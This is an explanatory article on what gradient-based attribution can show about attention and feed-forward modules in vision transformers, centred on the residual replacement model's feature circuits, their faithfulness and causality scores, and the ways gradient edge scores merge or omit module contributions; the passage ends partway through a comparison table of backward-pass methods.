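# What gradient-based attribution can and cannot say about attention and feed-forward modules in vision transformers

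## Vision transformers, their two kinds of module, and the claims one can make about them

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same structure. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer, the architecture behind language models, with as few changes as possible, using image patches in place of words. Each block has an attention layer, which copies information between vectors, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each vector on its own. These two modules do nearly all of the network's computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, often use gradients to measure the modules' influence without examining how they work.

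### From pixels to a class

ViT-B/16, which is often studied in interpretability work, is the "Base" size of the vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. It splits a 224 × 224 colour image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of width 768. (The two numbers match by coincidence; the "Large" model uses vectors of width 1024.) The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector for its place in the grid, because attention alone does not take into account where a patch came from. It also puts a class token, which starts out the same for every image, in front of the 196 vectors, making 197 tokens in total.

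The tokens go through 12 blocks. If x is the table of all 197 tokens, one block computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad y = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x')).$$

Attn is the attention layer, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward layer. LN is layer normalisation, which takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset.

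The plus signs matter most for interpretability because each module adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. After 12 blocks, a token's vector is its starting vector plus 24 module outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), which studies language models, calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every module reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another, and the stream itself does no processing. A module's output stays in the stream unless a later module adds something that cancels it.

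After the last block, the model normalises the class token, and a linear layer turns it into one score per class, called a logit. ImageNet, the usual benchmark, has 1,000 classes, and the model predicts the one with the highest logit. The final values of the 196 patch tokens are not used, so information about a patch can affect the prediction only if attention moves it to the class token. The feed-forward layer in block 12 still transforms all 196 patch tokens, but the results cannot affect the logits.

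### Attention heads

The attention layer of ViT-B/16 consists of 12 heads that run in parallel, each in a space of 64 dimensions. Let $x_i$ be token i after layer normalisation. A head first computes a query, a key and a value for every token:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

It then compares queries with keys, normalises the result, and uses it to mix the values:

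$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij} v_j.$$

The softmax turns the attention scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. All weights are positive, and the weights that token $i$ gives sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The head adds the vector $h_i$ to token $i$ in the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum over its 12 heads.

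The formulas have two parts. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which tokens attend to which. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable because, once the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, the head is a linear function of its input. Suppose a token on a zebra's belly gives most of its weight to patches on the neck. Explaining why it attends to the neck, which depends on queries and keys, does not explain what information it receives from there, which depends on values and outputs, or vice versa.

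A single head produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights for one image, and the model's 144 heads produce about 5.6 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image while others attend mainly to nearby patches, and that the average attention distance grows with depth.

### Feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token:

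$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ maps the 768 entries of a token to 3,072 hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $a$ of the token's entries, applies the GELU function to it, and multiplies a fixed vector, the neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$, by the result. The module's output for the token is the sum of these scaled vectors. GELU is $a\,\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU to weight inputs by their size, whereas the older ReLU function keeps positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For example, GELU turns an input of 2 into 1.95 and an input of −2 into −0.05.

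The slope of GELU is $\Phi(a) + a\,\varphi(a)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. It is about 1.09 at 2, exactly 0.5 at 0, and about −0.0005 at −4. A neuron whose input is −4 on one image therefore has almost no gradient on that image, even if another image would raise its input to 3 and produce a large output.

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a block, 4.7 million against 2.4 million for attention. They have also been harder to explain than attention. Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of their main analysis, partly because they had had much less success explaining them.

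Only attention moves information between tokens; the feed-forward layer and layer normalisation process each token independently. So if the stripes on a zebra's flank influence the class token, an attention head in some block must have carried that influence. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) uses this fact in vision transformers with an adjustable bottleneck on everything that attention writes to the residual stream. Adjusting the bottleneck takes the model from processing every patch in isolation to the standard network.

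### Gradients, patching, features and circuits

A single number m, such as the logit for "zebra", can summarise the model's output for one image. The gradient of m with respect to an internal activation is the list of slopes of m along each coordinate of that activation. If the slope along one coordinate of an attention head's output at a patch on the zebra's flank is 0.5, raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the zebra logit by about 0.005. One backward pass computes these slopes for every activation.

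Activation patching makes an actual change. One runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property of interest, overwrites one activation in one run with its value from the other, and reads off what happens to the output. With text, swapping a word produces the second input. A zebra covers many patches, so Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, segment the animal out of the photograph and have an inpainting model fill the hole with plausible background. Call the photograph clean and the zebra-less version corrupted. The effect of patching a component n is

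$$I(n) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

If we replace one head's output on the zebra photograph with its output on the empty savannah, and the zebra logit drops from 12 to 9, the effect is −3.

One can also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not equivalent. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, whereas patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can supply the stripe information, corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings back the zebra prediction.

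Attribution patching estimates the effect without the swap. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the estimate as the change in the activation times the gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corr}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For the same head, this might give −2.6 where the real swap gave −3. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of images to estimate the effect of every head and neuron at every token. Patching them separately in ViT-B/16 would take 28,368 forward passes for the 144 heads at 197 tokens, and more than seven million for the neurons. Attribution patching assumes that m changes linearly between the two values of the activation. Nanda introduced the technique in the post *Attribution Patching* and recommends it for generating hypotheses that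 slower experiments then test.

Heads and neurons are the units that the architecture provides, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions plus an error:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \epsilon = x - \hat x.$$

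TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that feature fires. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a feature in layer 5 that fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animals. It also reports a feature in layer 0 that fires on L-shaped corners, but only when the corner aligns with the patch grid rather than straddling several patches.

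A circuit is a subset of a model's components or features, with the connections between them, that is supposed to produce a behaviour. In the same work, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple starts with features for green in the early layers, adds features for round shapes from layer 6, and ends with a feature for this particular apple in layer 9.

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. With G the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit,

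$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the apple logit is 10 in the full model, 2 with every feature held at its median value, and 9 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 7/8. Żukowska and colleagues use a simpler criterion, which requires the circuit's classification accuracy to be at most a set tolerance below the full model's.

Research on explanations more broadly uses "faithful" in a wider sense. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call an explanation faithful if it correctly predicts what interventions do to the model, and plausible if it matches human intuition. A circuit that recognizes apples by combining "green" and "round" would be plausible whatever its faithfulness score.

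### Four kinds of claim

We can make four kinds of claim about what an attention head in block 9 does with the zebra photograph. They are worth distinguishing because each is stronger than the one before.

The least demanding claim about a module is that it matters for this output, for example that the zebra logit would be lower without this head. Activation patching tests this directly, and attribution patching estimates it. A patch can still mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites a result by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch reproduced the expected output through components that were disconnected or dormant. Such a patch shows that the intervention works, but not whether the unmodified model ever uses that route.

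A stronger claim is about what a module reads and writes, for example that a head reads stripes on the zebra's neck and adds "striped" to the class token. A single score for the whole head cannot establish this. Nanda illustrates the problem with a language model completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Patching shows that information about the repeated name moves from the second "John" to the end of the sentence in layers 7 and 8. This finding fits equally well with a model that first detects the repetition and then moves that fact, and with one that moves the name and does the comparison at the end. Similarly, a head that moves "striped" could receive the same score as one that moves raw light–dark edges for a later feed-forward layer to recognise.

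A still stronger claim explains why a head attends where it does, or why a neuron fires. Attention weights show where a head attends, but not why. Suppose a token on the zebra's left ear attends to the right ear. The head may match ears with ears, or it may attend to whatever lies three patches to the right, and both rules would produce the same attention map on this photograph. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses this ambiguity. It splits each token into a layer average, a part that depends only on grid position, and a remainder specific to the image, then measures how much of the query–key match comes from each. Neuron activations can be ambiguous in a similar way. A neuron that fires on every Granny Smith may need only green, or it may need both green and a round shape.

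The most demanding claim is that the account predicts what happens on new inputs and under new interventions. If the head matches ears with ears, then moving the right ear in the image should move the attention with it, and painting the ear out should remove it. The ideal version of this test is called causal abstraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a high-level description as correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Patching results alone do not establish this claim because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, they do not show what happens on inputs outside the distribution tested.

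A claim is stronger the more rival accounts it rules out, but establishing a strong claim does not necessarily establish the weaker ones. A researcher might show why an attention head makes each patch attend to its left-hand neighbour, and then find that deleting the head changes no predictions.

Published work often blurs these distinctions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: correlations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same input under a change nobody made. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. They went through 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That proportion is rough, because this was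 a pilot study that assigned rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers may use out of habit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims required. The papers relied on scores such as faithfulness instead.

Gradients fit awkwardly into Pearl's scheme. A gradient is more than a correlation because it gives the exact effect of an intervention, but that intervention is infinitely small and made at a single input. Joshi and colleagues list inferring a general causal role from local sensitivity as a common overreach. This inference is harder to check in vision than in language, because image patches are continuous rather than discrete like words, and attention is usually dense, with no clear units of meaning to attach a computation to.

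Gradient scores estimate importance, the weakest of the four claims. Circuit methods for vision transformers nevertheless use them to describe how a model reaches its answer. For example, the residual replacement model is a surrogate that uses such scores to link features in successive layers, and its developers write that it "only indirectly captures" what the attention and feed-forward modules do. Other tools examine the computation inside a module. Transcoders, for instance, are sparse networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Anyone making a claim about a particular head or neuron eventually has to ask which of the four claims gradients can support and which require other kinds of experiment.

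## Tracing features through the residual stream with gradients

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* explains how a vision transformer reaches a class by following features through the residual stream. Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University published it in September 2025. Their graphs have no nodes for attention heads or feed-forward layers. For each pair of features in adjacent layers, a single number derived from a gradient summarizes everything the block does between them. The method is therefore a good test of how much a gradient can reveal about modules that the graph leaves out.

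### Features at every layer

Kim and colleagues trained a separate TopK sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They trained the autoencoders on every token of the ImageNet images, including the class token. For each layer, they chose an autoencoder size that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

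Each autoencoder's error enters the graph as one extra node, so this step loses no information, although part of the information sits in a node that nobody can interpret. (A second training run may also produce a different set of features.)

In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 participants with no background in interpretability rated features as more interpretable than raw neurons at every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features respond to things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and found mostly colours and lines in early layers and mostly objects and their parts in late ones.

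### Scoring an edge

An edge connects a feature u in one layer to a feature d in the next. Its score is

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u - u').$$

The first factor is the slope of the class score m with respect to d. Kim and colleagues take m to be the logit of the target class minus the average logit over all classes. The middle factor is the slope of d with respect to u, and the last is the distance between u's activation on this image and its median activation u′ over the dataset.

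Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 on a photograph of an apple and a median activation of 0. If each unit of "green" adds 0.4 to a "round green fruit" feature in the next layer, and each unit of that feature adds 0.5 to the apple score, the edge between the two features scores 0.5 × 0.4 × (3 − 0) = 0.6. This is attribution patching with two changes. The median activation replaces the activation on a corrupted image, so the method needs only one photograph, and the sign is reversed, so a positive score means the feature supported the class.

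To build a circuit, Kim and colleagues start at the last layer and keep the k features with the highest scores for the target class. They then move back one layer, score each feature by the sum of its edges into the features they have already kept, and again keep the top k. They repeat this until they reach the first layer.

Earlier methods, such as the one *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced for language models, chose features by their total effect on the output through all later features, including those outside the circuit. For example, a "wooden table" feature might raise the apple score only through a "kitchen" feature that ranks too low to be kept. Selecting by total effect would include the table feature even though the circuit lacks the kitchen feature it acts through. Scoring features by their edges to selected features excludes it.

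### Averaging over tokens

The formula above treats u and d as single numbers, but each feature has one activation for each of the 197 tokens. Kim and colleagues average each feature over the tokens and add up the edge scores for all pairs of tokens:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \nabla_{d_j} m \;\, \nabla_{u_i} d_j \;\, (u_i - u_i').$$

Here the earlier feature fires at token i and the later one at token j, so a single edge sums 38,809 terms, one for each pair of tokens. Calculating these terms separately takes a lot of compute because one backward pass gives the slopes of only one output. A layer with 3,000 features would need a pass for every feature at every token, or 591,000 passes.

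The Jacobian-vector trick avoids this by changing the order of the operations. The slopes $\nabla_{d_j} m$ are already known from one earlier pass, so they can be treated as constants and moved inside the gradient:

$$\sum_{i} \nabla_{u_i}\Big[\sum_{j} (\nabla_{d_j} m)\, d_j\Big](u_i - u_i').$$

The bracket is a single number, a weighted sum of the later feature's activations, so one backward pass from it gives the slopes for every upstream feature at every token. The layer now needs 3,000 passes instead of 591,000. This reduces the number of passes by a factor equal to the number of tokens, which is why Kim and colleagues report a speed-up of about 200 times. Scoring a whole image takes a few seconds on one graphics card, and the method computes the summed score exactly.

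Summing loses information. If a feature supports the class at patches on the animal and opposes it equally at patches in the background, its edge scores zero. The sum also mixes pairs with i = j and i ≠ j. A term with i ≠ j must have passed through an attention head, whereas a term with i = j may have come through the feed-forward layer, the skip connection, or a head that attends to its own token. The graph therefore loses the most direct sign that attention was involved.

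The averaged graph also loses exchanges between the patches and the class token, which alone determines the prediction, because it treats a "wheel" feature on the patches and a "wheel" feature on the class token as the same node. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these exchanges may matter and leave them to future work.

Two backward passes per feature, instead of one, are enough to separate patch-to-class from patch-to-patch influence. One pass covers the class-token term in the sum over j, and the other covers the patch terms. Each pass already returns a separate slope for every upstream token i, so no further passes are needed.

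### The case for leaving so much out

Kim and colleagues simplified the graph for good reasons. A circuit with three features in each of 11 layers has 33 nodes and at most nine edges between each pair of neighbouring layers. Someone can look up the images that activate each feature and check the whole circuit in an afternoon. If every token had its own copy of the three features, each layer would have 591 nodes, with 349,281 possible edges to the next layer. Most of the extra nodes would also be redundant, since dozens of neighbouring patches on an apple all carry "green".

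Photographs also lack the fixed positions that make it useful to analyze tokens separately in some studies of language, since an ear may appear in any patch. Marks and colleagues analyze each position separately when all their sentences follow one template and the subject is always, say, the second word. For text without a template, they sum over positions, much as Kim and colleagues do for images.

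Every influence on the output passes through the residual stream at every layer, so a graph of the stream that connects only adjacent layers includes every route. A graph of modules needs a possible edge from each head to every later module, so the number of edges grows with the square of the number of layers and heads. Żukowska and colleagues, who test such edges by patching, had to merge the inputs of all heads in a block to keep their search feasible.

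Splitting each edge among the attention heads might not make the graph more readable either. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares language models that have dense attention with models trained further to attend sparsely. In one example, with the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty heads carried the connections in the dense model, against five in the sparse one. Vision transformers usually have dense attention, so an edge that looks simple in the residual graph may well combine contributions from dozens of heads. The short graph is therefore a good choice for a readable picture of how image features develop, but it is less suited to explaining a module.

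### An apple, a curve and a freight car

Kim and colleagues checked how far features persist across layers in the Granny Smith circuit, which has three features per layer. For each feature, they found the one in the next layer with the most similar direction. That feature was always in the circuit, and for most pairs of layers the strongest edge also led to it. Much of the graph therefore shows the residual stream carrying a feature forward unchanged.

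The exceptions are more informative about computation. Between layers 3 and 4, two features have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to the same later feature and together reach 0.62, which suggests that the block combines them. Between layers 8 and 9, the error term seems to account for much of the computation. The Granny Smith feature first appears at this step, so the graph is least complete where the model recognises the apple.

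The same procedure can explain a feature in the middle of the network if m is that feature's activation instead of a class score. The circuit for a layer-3 detector of upward-bulging curves runs from colour contrasts in layer 0 to a line detector in layer 1 and a simpler curve detector in layer 2. Researchers had found a similar sequence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. A feed-forward layer alone could turn lines that meet inside one patch into a curve. If the lines lie in neighbouring patches, attention must first move information between those patches. The circuit looks the same in both cases because it doesn't identify tokens or modules.

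ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti. In the circuit for one such photograph, the "freight car" feature in layer 10 receives its strongest input from the graffiti, container and wheel features in layer 9. Kim and colleagues ablated the graffiti feature in the running model. They did the same for six other classes with known spurious cues, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. Each time, they chose the feature by eye from the circuit of a single image.

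They then tested how well the class score separated images that contain the real object from images that contain only its companion. Removing one feature per class raised the mean area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy went from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, reaches 0.917. The small gap between the two methods is good evidence that the removed features affect the class score, including in images other than the one used to find them.

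The edit gives no comparable evidence about the edge from graffiti to freight car, because removing a feature removes all of its influence at once. The edit would also work under several accounts of what the block in between does. A head might copy "graffiti" from patches on the wagon's side into the class token. Or the class token might already hold graffiti, container and wheel, and the feed-forward layer might turn the combination into "freight car".

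### High faithfulness, moderate causality

Kim and colleagues evaluated their circuits for faithfulness, completeness and causality on 1,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Completeness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit's features are ablated. The table gives 100% minus this share, so higher is better. For faithfulness and completeness, they set each ablated feature to its median value. For causality, they ablated the circuit's features in one layer and measured the fractional drop in the activations of its features in a later layer, averaged over features and pairs of layers.

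| Circuit in ViT-B/16 | Faithfulness | 100% − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Features chosen by total effect | 64.9% | 94.2% | 46.9% |
| + chosen by edges to selected features | 74.2% | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| + corrected gradient | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |
| Cross-layer attribution | 56.3% | 92.5% | 57.2% |

The corrected gradient follows *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), which holds parts of each module constant in the backward pass. The correction adds about 20 points of faithfulness, twice as much as choosing by edges does. For neuron circuits, it raises faithfulness from 26.3% to 61.4%. The complete method reaches 85.1% on DINOv2 and 82.3% on CLIP, so the improvement is not limited to one model.

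Each percentage, including the 94.1%, is an area under a curve over circuits that range from no features to all of them, with values capped at 100%. It therefore does not describe a circuit of any one size. The full set scores 100% by definition, which helps explain why random features reach 30.2%. The smallest non-empty circuits in the average have about 0.1% of a layer's features. Layer 8 of the ViT has at least 3,064 features, so the three-feature graphs of apples and freight cars are at the very small end of the range.

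The original attention and feed-forward layers keep running during these tests. Kim and colleagues describe ablation as an edit to features in the residual stream, and something must then compute the next layer from the edited one. The edges cannot do this, because an edge is a score for one image and not a function from one layer's features to the next. Kim and colleagues use the same faithfulness formula as Marks and colleagues, who state that they run the model itself with every node outside the circuit ablated. The causality test also makes sense only if the original blocks are running, since they must carry the effect of an ablation to later layers.

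"Replacement" therefore applies to the contents of the residual stream, and the modules stay as they were. By contrast, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) rebuilds the output of each feed-forward layer from sparse features of that layer and earlier ones, then substitutes the result for the layer's output while the model runs. If performance holds up, the sparse features are doing the feed-forward layer's job. In the residual replacement model, 94.1% means that the kept features give the intact modules enough information to reproduce most of the class score. The figure could be just as high without anyone understanding how the modules do this.

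Faithfulness and causality can differ widely because the faithfulness test resets everything outside the circuit, while the causality test leaves it alone. Suppose a later feature d equals the larger of two earlier features, u and r, and the class score equals d. Both u and r fire at 4 on this image and have a median of 0, and the circuit consists of u and d. If we reset r, d is still 4, so faithfulness is 100%. If we reset u and d, the score falls to zero, so the circuit is also perfectly complete. But if we reset only u, r keeps d at 4, so causality is zero.

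Real networks have many such spare routes, including features outside the circuit, the error term and heads in later blocks that can supply the same information again. Two properties of the metric have the same effect. First, it gives every feature in the circuit equal weight, including those that hardly affect the class, whereas faithfulness depends only on the class score. Second, ablation sets features to their medians instead of zero, so a later feature that is active on most photographs will usually keep part of its activation whichever earlier features are ablated.

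A causality of 54.5% is therefore compatible with a faithfulness of 94.1%, but it limits what we can conclude from the circuit's edges. Random features already score 35.6% on causality, and the circuit covers about 29% of the distance from that baseline to 100%. On faithfulness, it covers about 92%. Kim and colleagues have much stronger evidence that they found the right features than that they found how one feature produces the next.

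Cross-layer attribution shows the opposite pattern, with the highest causality in the table and much lower faithfulness. Rajaram and colleagues devised it for convolutional networks, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes its score as activation times gradient between neurons in different layers. Kim and colleagues explain that it selects units for their effect on the next layers and gives less weight to the final output. They wrote their own version because the original code was not public, so the exact gap between the methods should be read with some caution. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat either metric as a substitute for the other.

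### Four paths in one edge

An edge between adjacent layers crosses one block, and the block's two equations determine what the edge contains. Let $J_A$ be the matrix of slopes of the attention layer's output with respect to the residual stream that enters it, at the values this image produces, and let $J_M$ be the same for the feed-forward layer. Both include the layer normalisation in front of the module. Attention adds its output to the stream, so the slope of the stream after attention is $I + J_A$, where I is the identity matrix. The feed-forward layer then multiplies this by $I + J_M$:

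$$(I + J_M)(I + J_A) = I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A.$$

The four terms are four paths through the block. Information can pass by both modules, go through attention only, go through the feed-forward layer only, or go through attention and then the feed-forward layer. Now let $w_u$ be the direction that feature u writes and $e_d$ the direction along which the next autoencoder reads feature d. Apart from the autoencoder's own rescaling, the middle factor of the edge score is

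$$\nabla_u d = e_d^{\top}\,(I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A)\,w_u.$$

The first path contributes $e_d^{\top} w_u$, which depends only on the weights of the two autoencoders. It is large whenever the later feature reads from nearly the same direction that the earlier feature writes to. This is the persistence that Kim and colleagues observed in the apple circuit, and a strong edge of this kind may include no contribution from either module. The modules contribute the other three terms, but the score gives only the sum of all four.

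If each matrix is replaced by a single number, it is easy to construct two blocks that do different things but receive the same edge.

| Path | Block with $J_A = 0.5$, $J_M = -0.4$ | Block with $J_A = 0$, $J_M = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Past both modules | 1 | 1 |
| Attention only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer only | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Attention, then feed-forward layer | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

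In the first block, attention strengthens the feature by half and the feed-forward layer then removes 40% of the result. In the second block, attention does nothing and the feed-forward layer reduces the feature by a tenth. If the later feature has a slope of 2 on the class score and the earlier one is one unit above its median, both edges score 1.8, and the two circuits look identical. Removing the attention layer's contribution would distinguish them, because the residual sum would drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the first block and stay at 0.9 in the second.

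Paths do cancel in real vision transformers. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) multiplied the slopes along each path and added up the products while the input changed gradually from an average ImageNet image to the photograph. The contributions of all paths then sum to the difference in output between the two images. In a ViT-B/16, they chose two blocks at a time and sorted paths by whether they went through an attention head or bypassed all the heads in each block.

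In all four ImageNet classes the study examined (pill bottle, mailbag, tape player and convertible), paths through a head in both block 1 and block 5 had a small net contribution, made up of positive and negative parts of similar size. These contributions also changed sign between images of the same class, so averaging over a class would hide them further. The study supports the constructed example only indirectly, because it shows cancellation between heads in two different blocks and does not separate the feed-forward layers, whereas in the example the attention and feed-forward layers of one block partly cancel. It does establish that large opposing effects can produce a small net score in this architecture.

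### Which losses are recoverable

The information lost by summing the four paths is the easiest to recover. One can separate the paths by running the backward pass with the gradient blocked at the output of the attention layer, at the output of the feed-forward layer, at both, or at neither. For the first block in the table, the results are 0.6, 1.5, 1 and 0.9, respectively. Subtracting the third result from the first two gives −0.4 for the feed-forward layer alone and 0.5 for attention alone, and the remaining −0.2 belongs to the path through both. This requires four passes instead of one for each later feature. The attention term can be split further into one term per head.

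Marks and colleagues separate the paths differently, by training autoencoders on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers as well as on the residual stream, so that modules have their own nodes. To score a direct edge from one residual layer to the next, they subtract the influence that passes through the module nodes. Their model, Pythia-70M, runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so no path within a layer goes through both. In a vision transformer that runs them in sequence, the same subtraction would count the path through both modules twice, once at each module's node, unless the backward pass held the other module fixed.

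This kind of split scores the right module by how much credit passes through it on this image, but it doesn't show what the module reads and writes.

Splitting cannot recover a path that the backward pass leaves out. The corrected gradient that produces the 94.1% treats attention weights as constants, so $J_A$ includes what a head copies but not how a feature changes where the head attends. For example, if "striped" on one patch makes the class token attend to that patch, and the head then copies a different feature from it, "striped" gets no credit for this effect. The correction also holds constant part of the GELU function and the divisor in layer normalisation.

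The step that improves faithfulness most also removes from the gradient some of the operations that make the modules nonlinear. It may well choose better features, as the scores indicate, while describing the modules less fully. The faithfulness test would not detect this omission, because the real attention weights are still used during the test.

The last loss of information comes from taking slopes at one image, and it would remain even if every path were separate and nothing were frozen. Suppose one later feature is the product of two earlier features, "green" and "round", and another is their sum. On an apple where both earlier features equal 1, each has a slope of 1 on each later feature, so all four edges have the same middle factor. A circuit drawn from the apple therefore cannot show that the product needs both properties while the sum needs only one. The difference appears on a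 green square, where "round" is 0, the product is 0 and the sum is 1.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds such graphs from transcoders and states their scope explicitly. It holds attention patterns, normalisation factors and other nonlinear steps at their values for one input. The resulting model is linear around that input, and the attributions are exact for this linear model. They do not show what the original model does further from that input, where attention patterns and active neurons change.

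Marks and colleagues found that single-point gradients estimated most feature effects well but underestimated those in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Averaging the slopes at ten points between the two activations being compared improved the estimates considerably. Kim and colleagues use one point per image. More points would give a better estimate of how far the class score falls when "green" goes from 3 to its median, but one average slope per feature still wouldn't show whether "green" affects the score alone or only together with "round".

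Gradient attribution also leaves out effects on inactive features. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the largest activations and sets the others to zero, and the gradient of a zeroed feature is also zero. If a head on the apple photograph suppresses a "tennis ball" feature that roundness and a greenish colour would otherwise have activated, all edges into that feature are zero. The circuit therefore omits the suppression, even though it may be an important part of how the model avoids the wrong class.

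## Choosing how the gradient passes through each module

A backward pass starts at the class score and multiplies slopes, one operation at a time, until it reaches the activation of interest. Most operations in a vision transformer are linear, so their slopes are fixed weights. The exceptions are the softmax in attention, the GELU in the feed-forward layer, the division in layer normalisation, and any product of two quantities that both depend on the image, such as queries and keys. Researchers must choose which slope to use for each of these, and the choice can turn a positive attribution score negative or zero. The gradient correction that made circuits more faithful in the residual replacement model is one such choice.

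### Five ways to run the backward pass

Attribution patching uses the plain gradient, which is the exact slope of every operation at the given image, and assumes this slope stays constant over the whole change in activation.

Integrated gradients drops that assumption. It takes slopes at many points between a baseline $\bar x$ and the input $x$ and averages them:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\bar x + \alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

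The baseline may be a black image, or an activation's value when the model is given a corrupted photograph. In theory, the attribution scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input or activation. Each point between the two requires one backward pass, and people typically use ten to fifty points.

Mehri and colleagues' LibraGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged and removes or scales some of the slopes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the slopes in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that distribute the class score backward layer by layer and are designed to keep the total constant. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes GIM (gradient interaction modifications), which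 estimates the effect of changing several interacting activations at once.

GELU(a) = a Φ(a) is the product of the input a and a gate Φ(a), which lies between 0 and 1. The table uses this factorization.

| Method | Softmax | GELU | LayerNorm | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope at this image | Slope at this image | Slope at this image, including the divisor's | Full slope for each factor |
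| Integrated gradients | Average slope along the path | Average slope along the path | Average slope along the path | Average slope along the path |
| LibraGrad | Constant attention weights | Constant gate Φ(a) | Constant divisor | Half to each factor, or everything to one if the other is constant |
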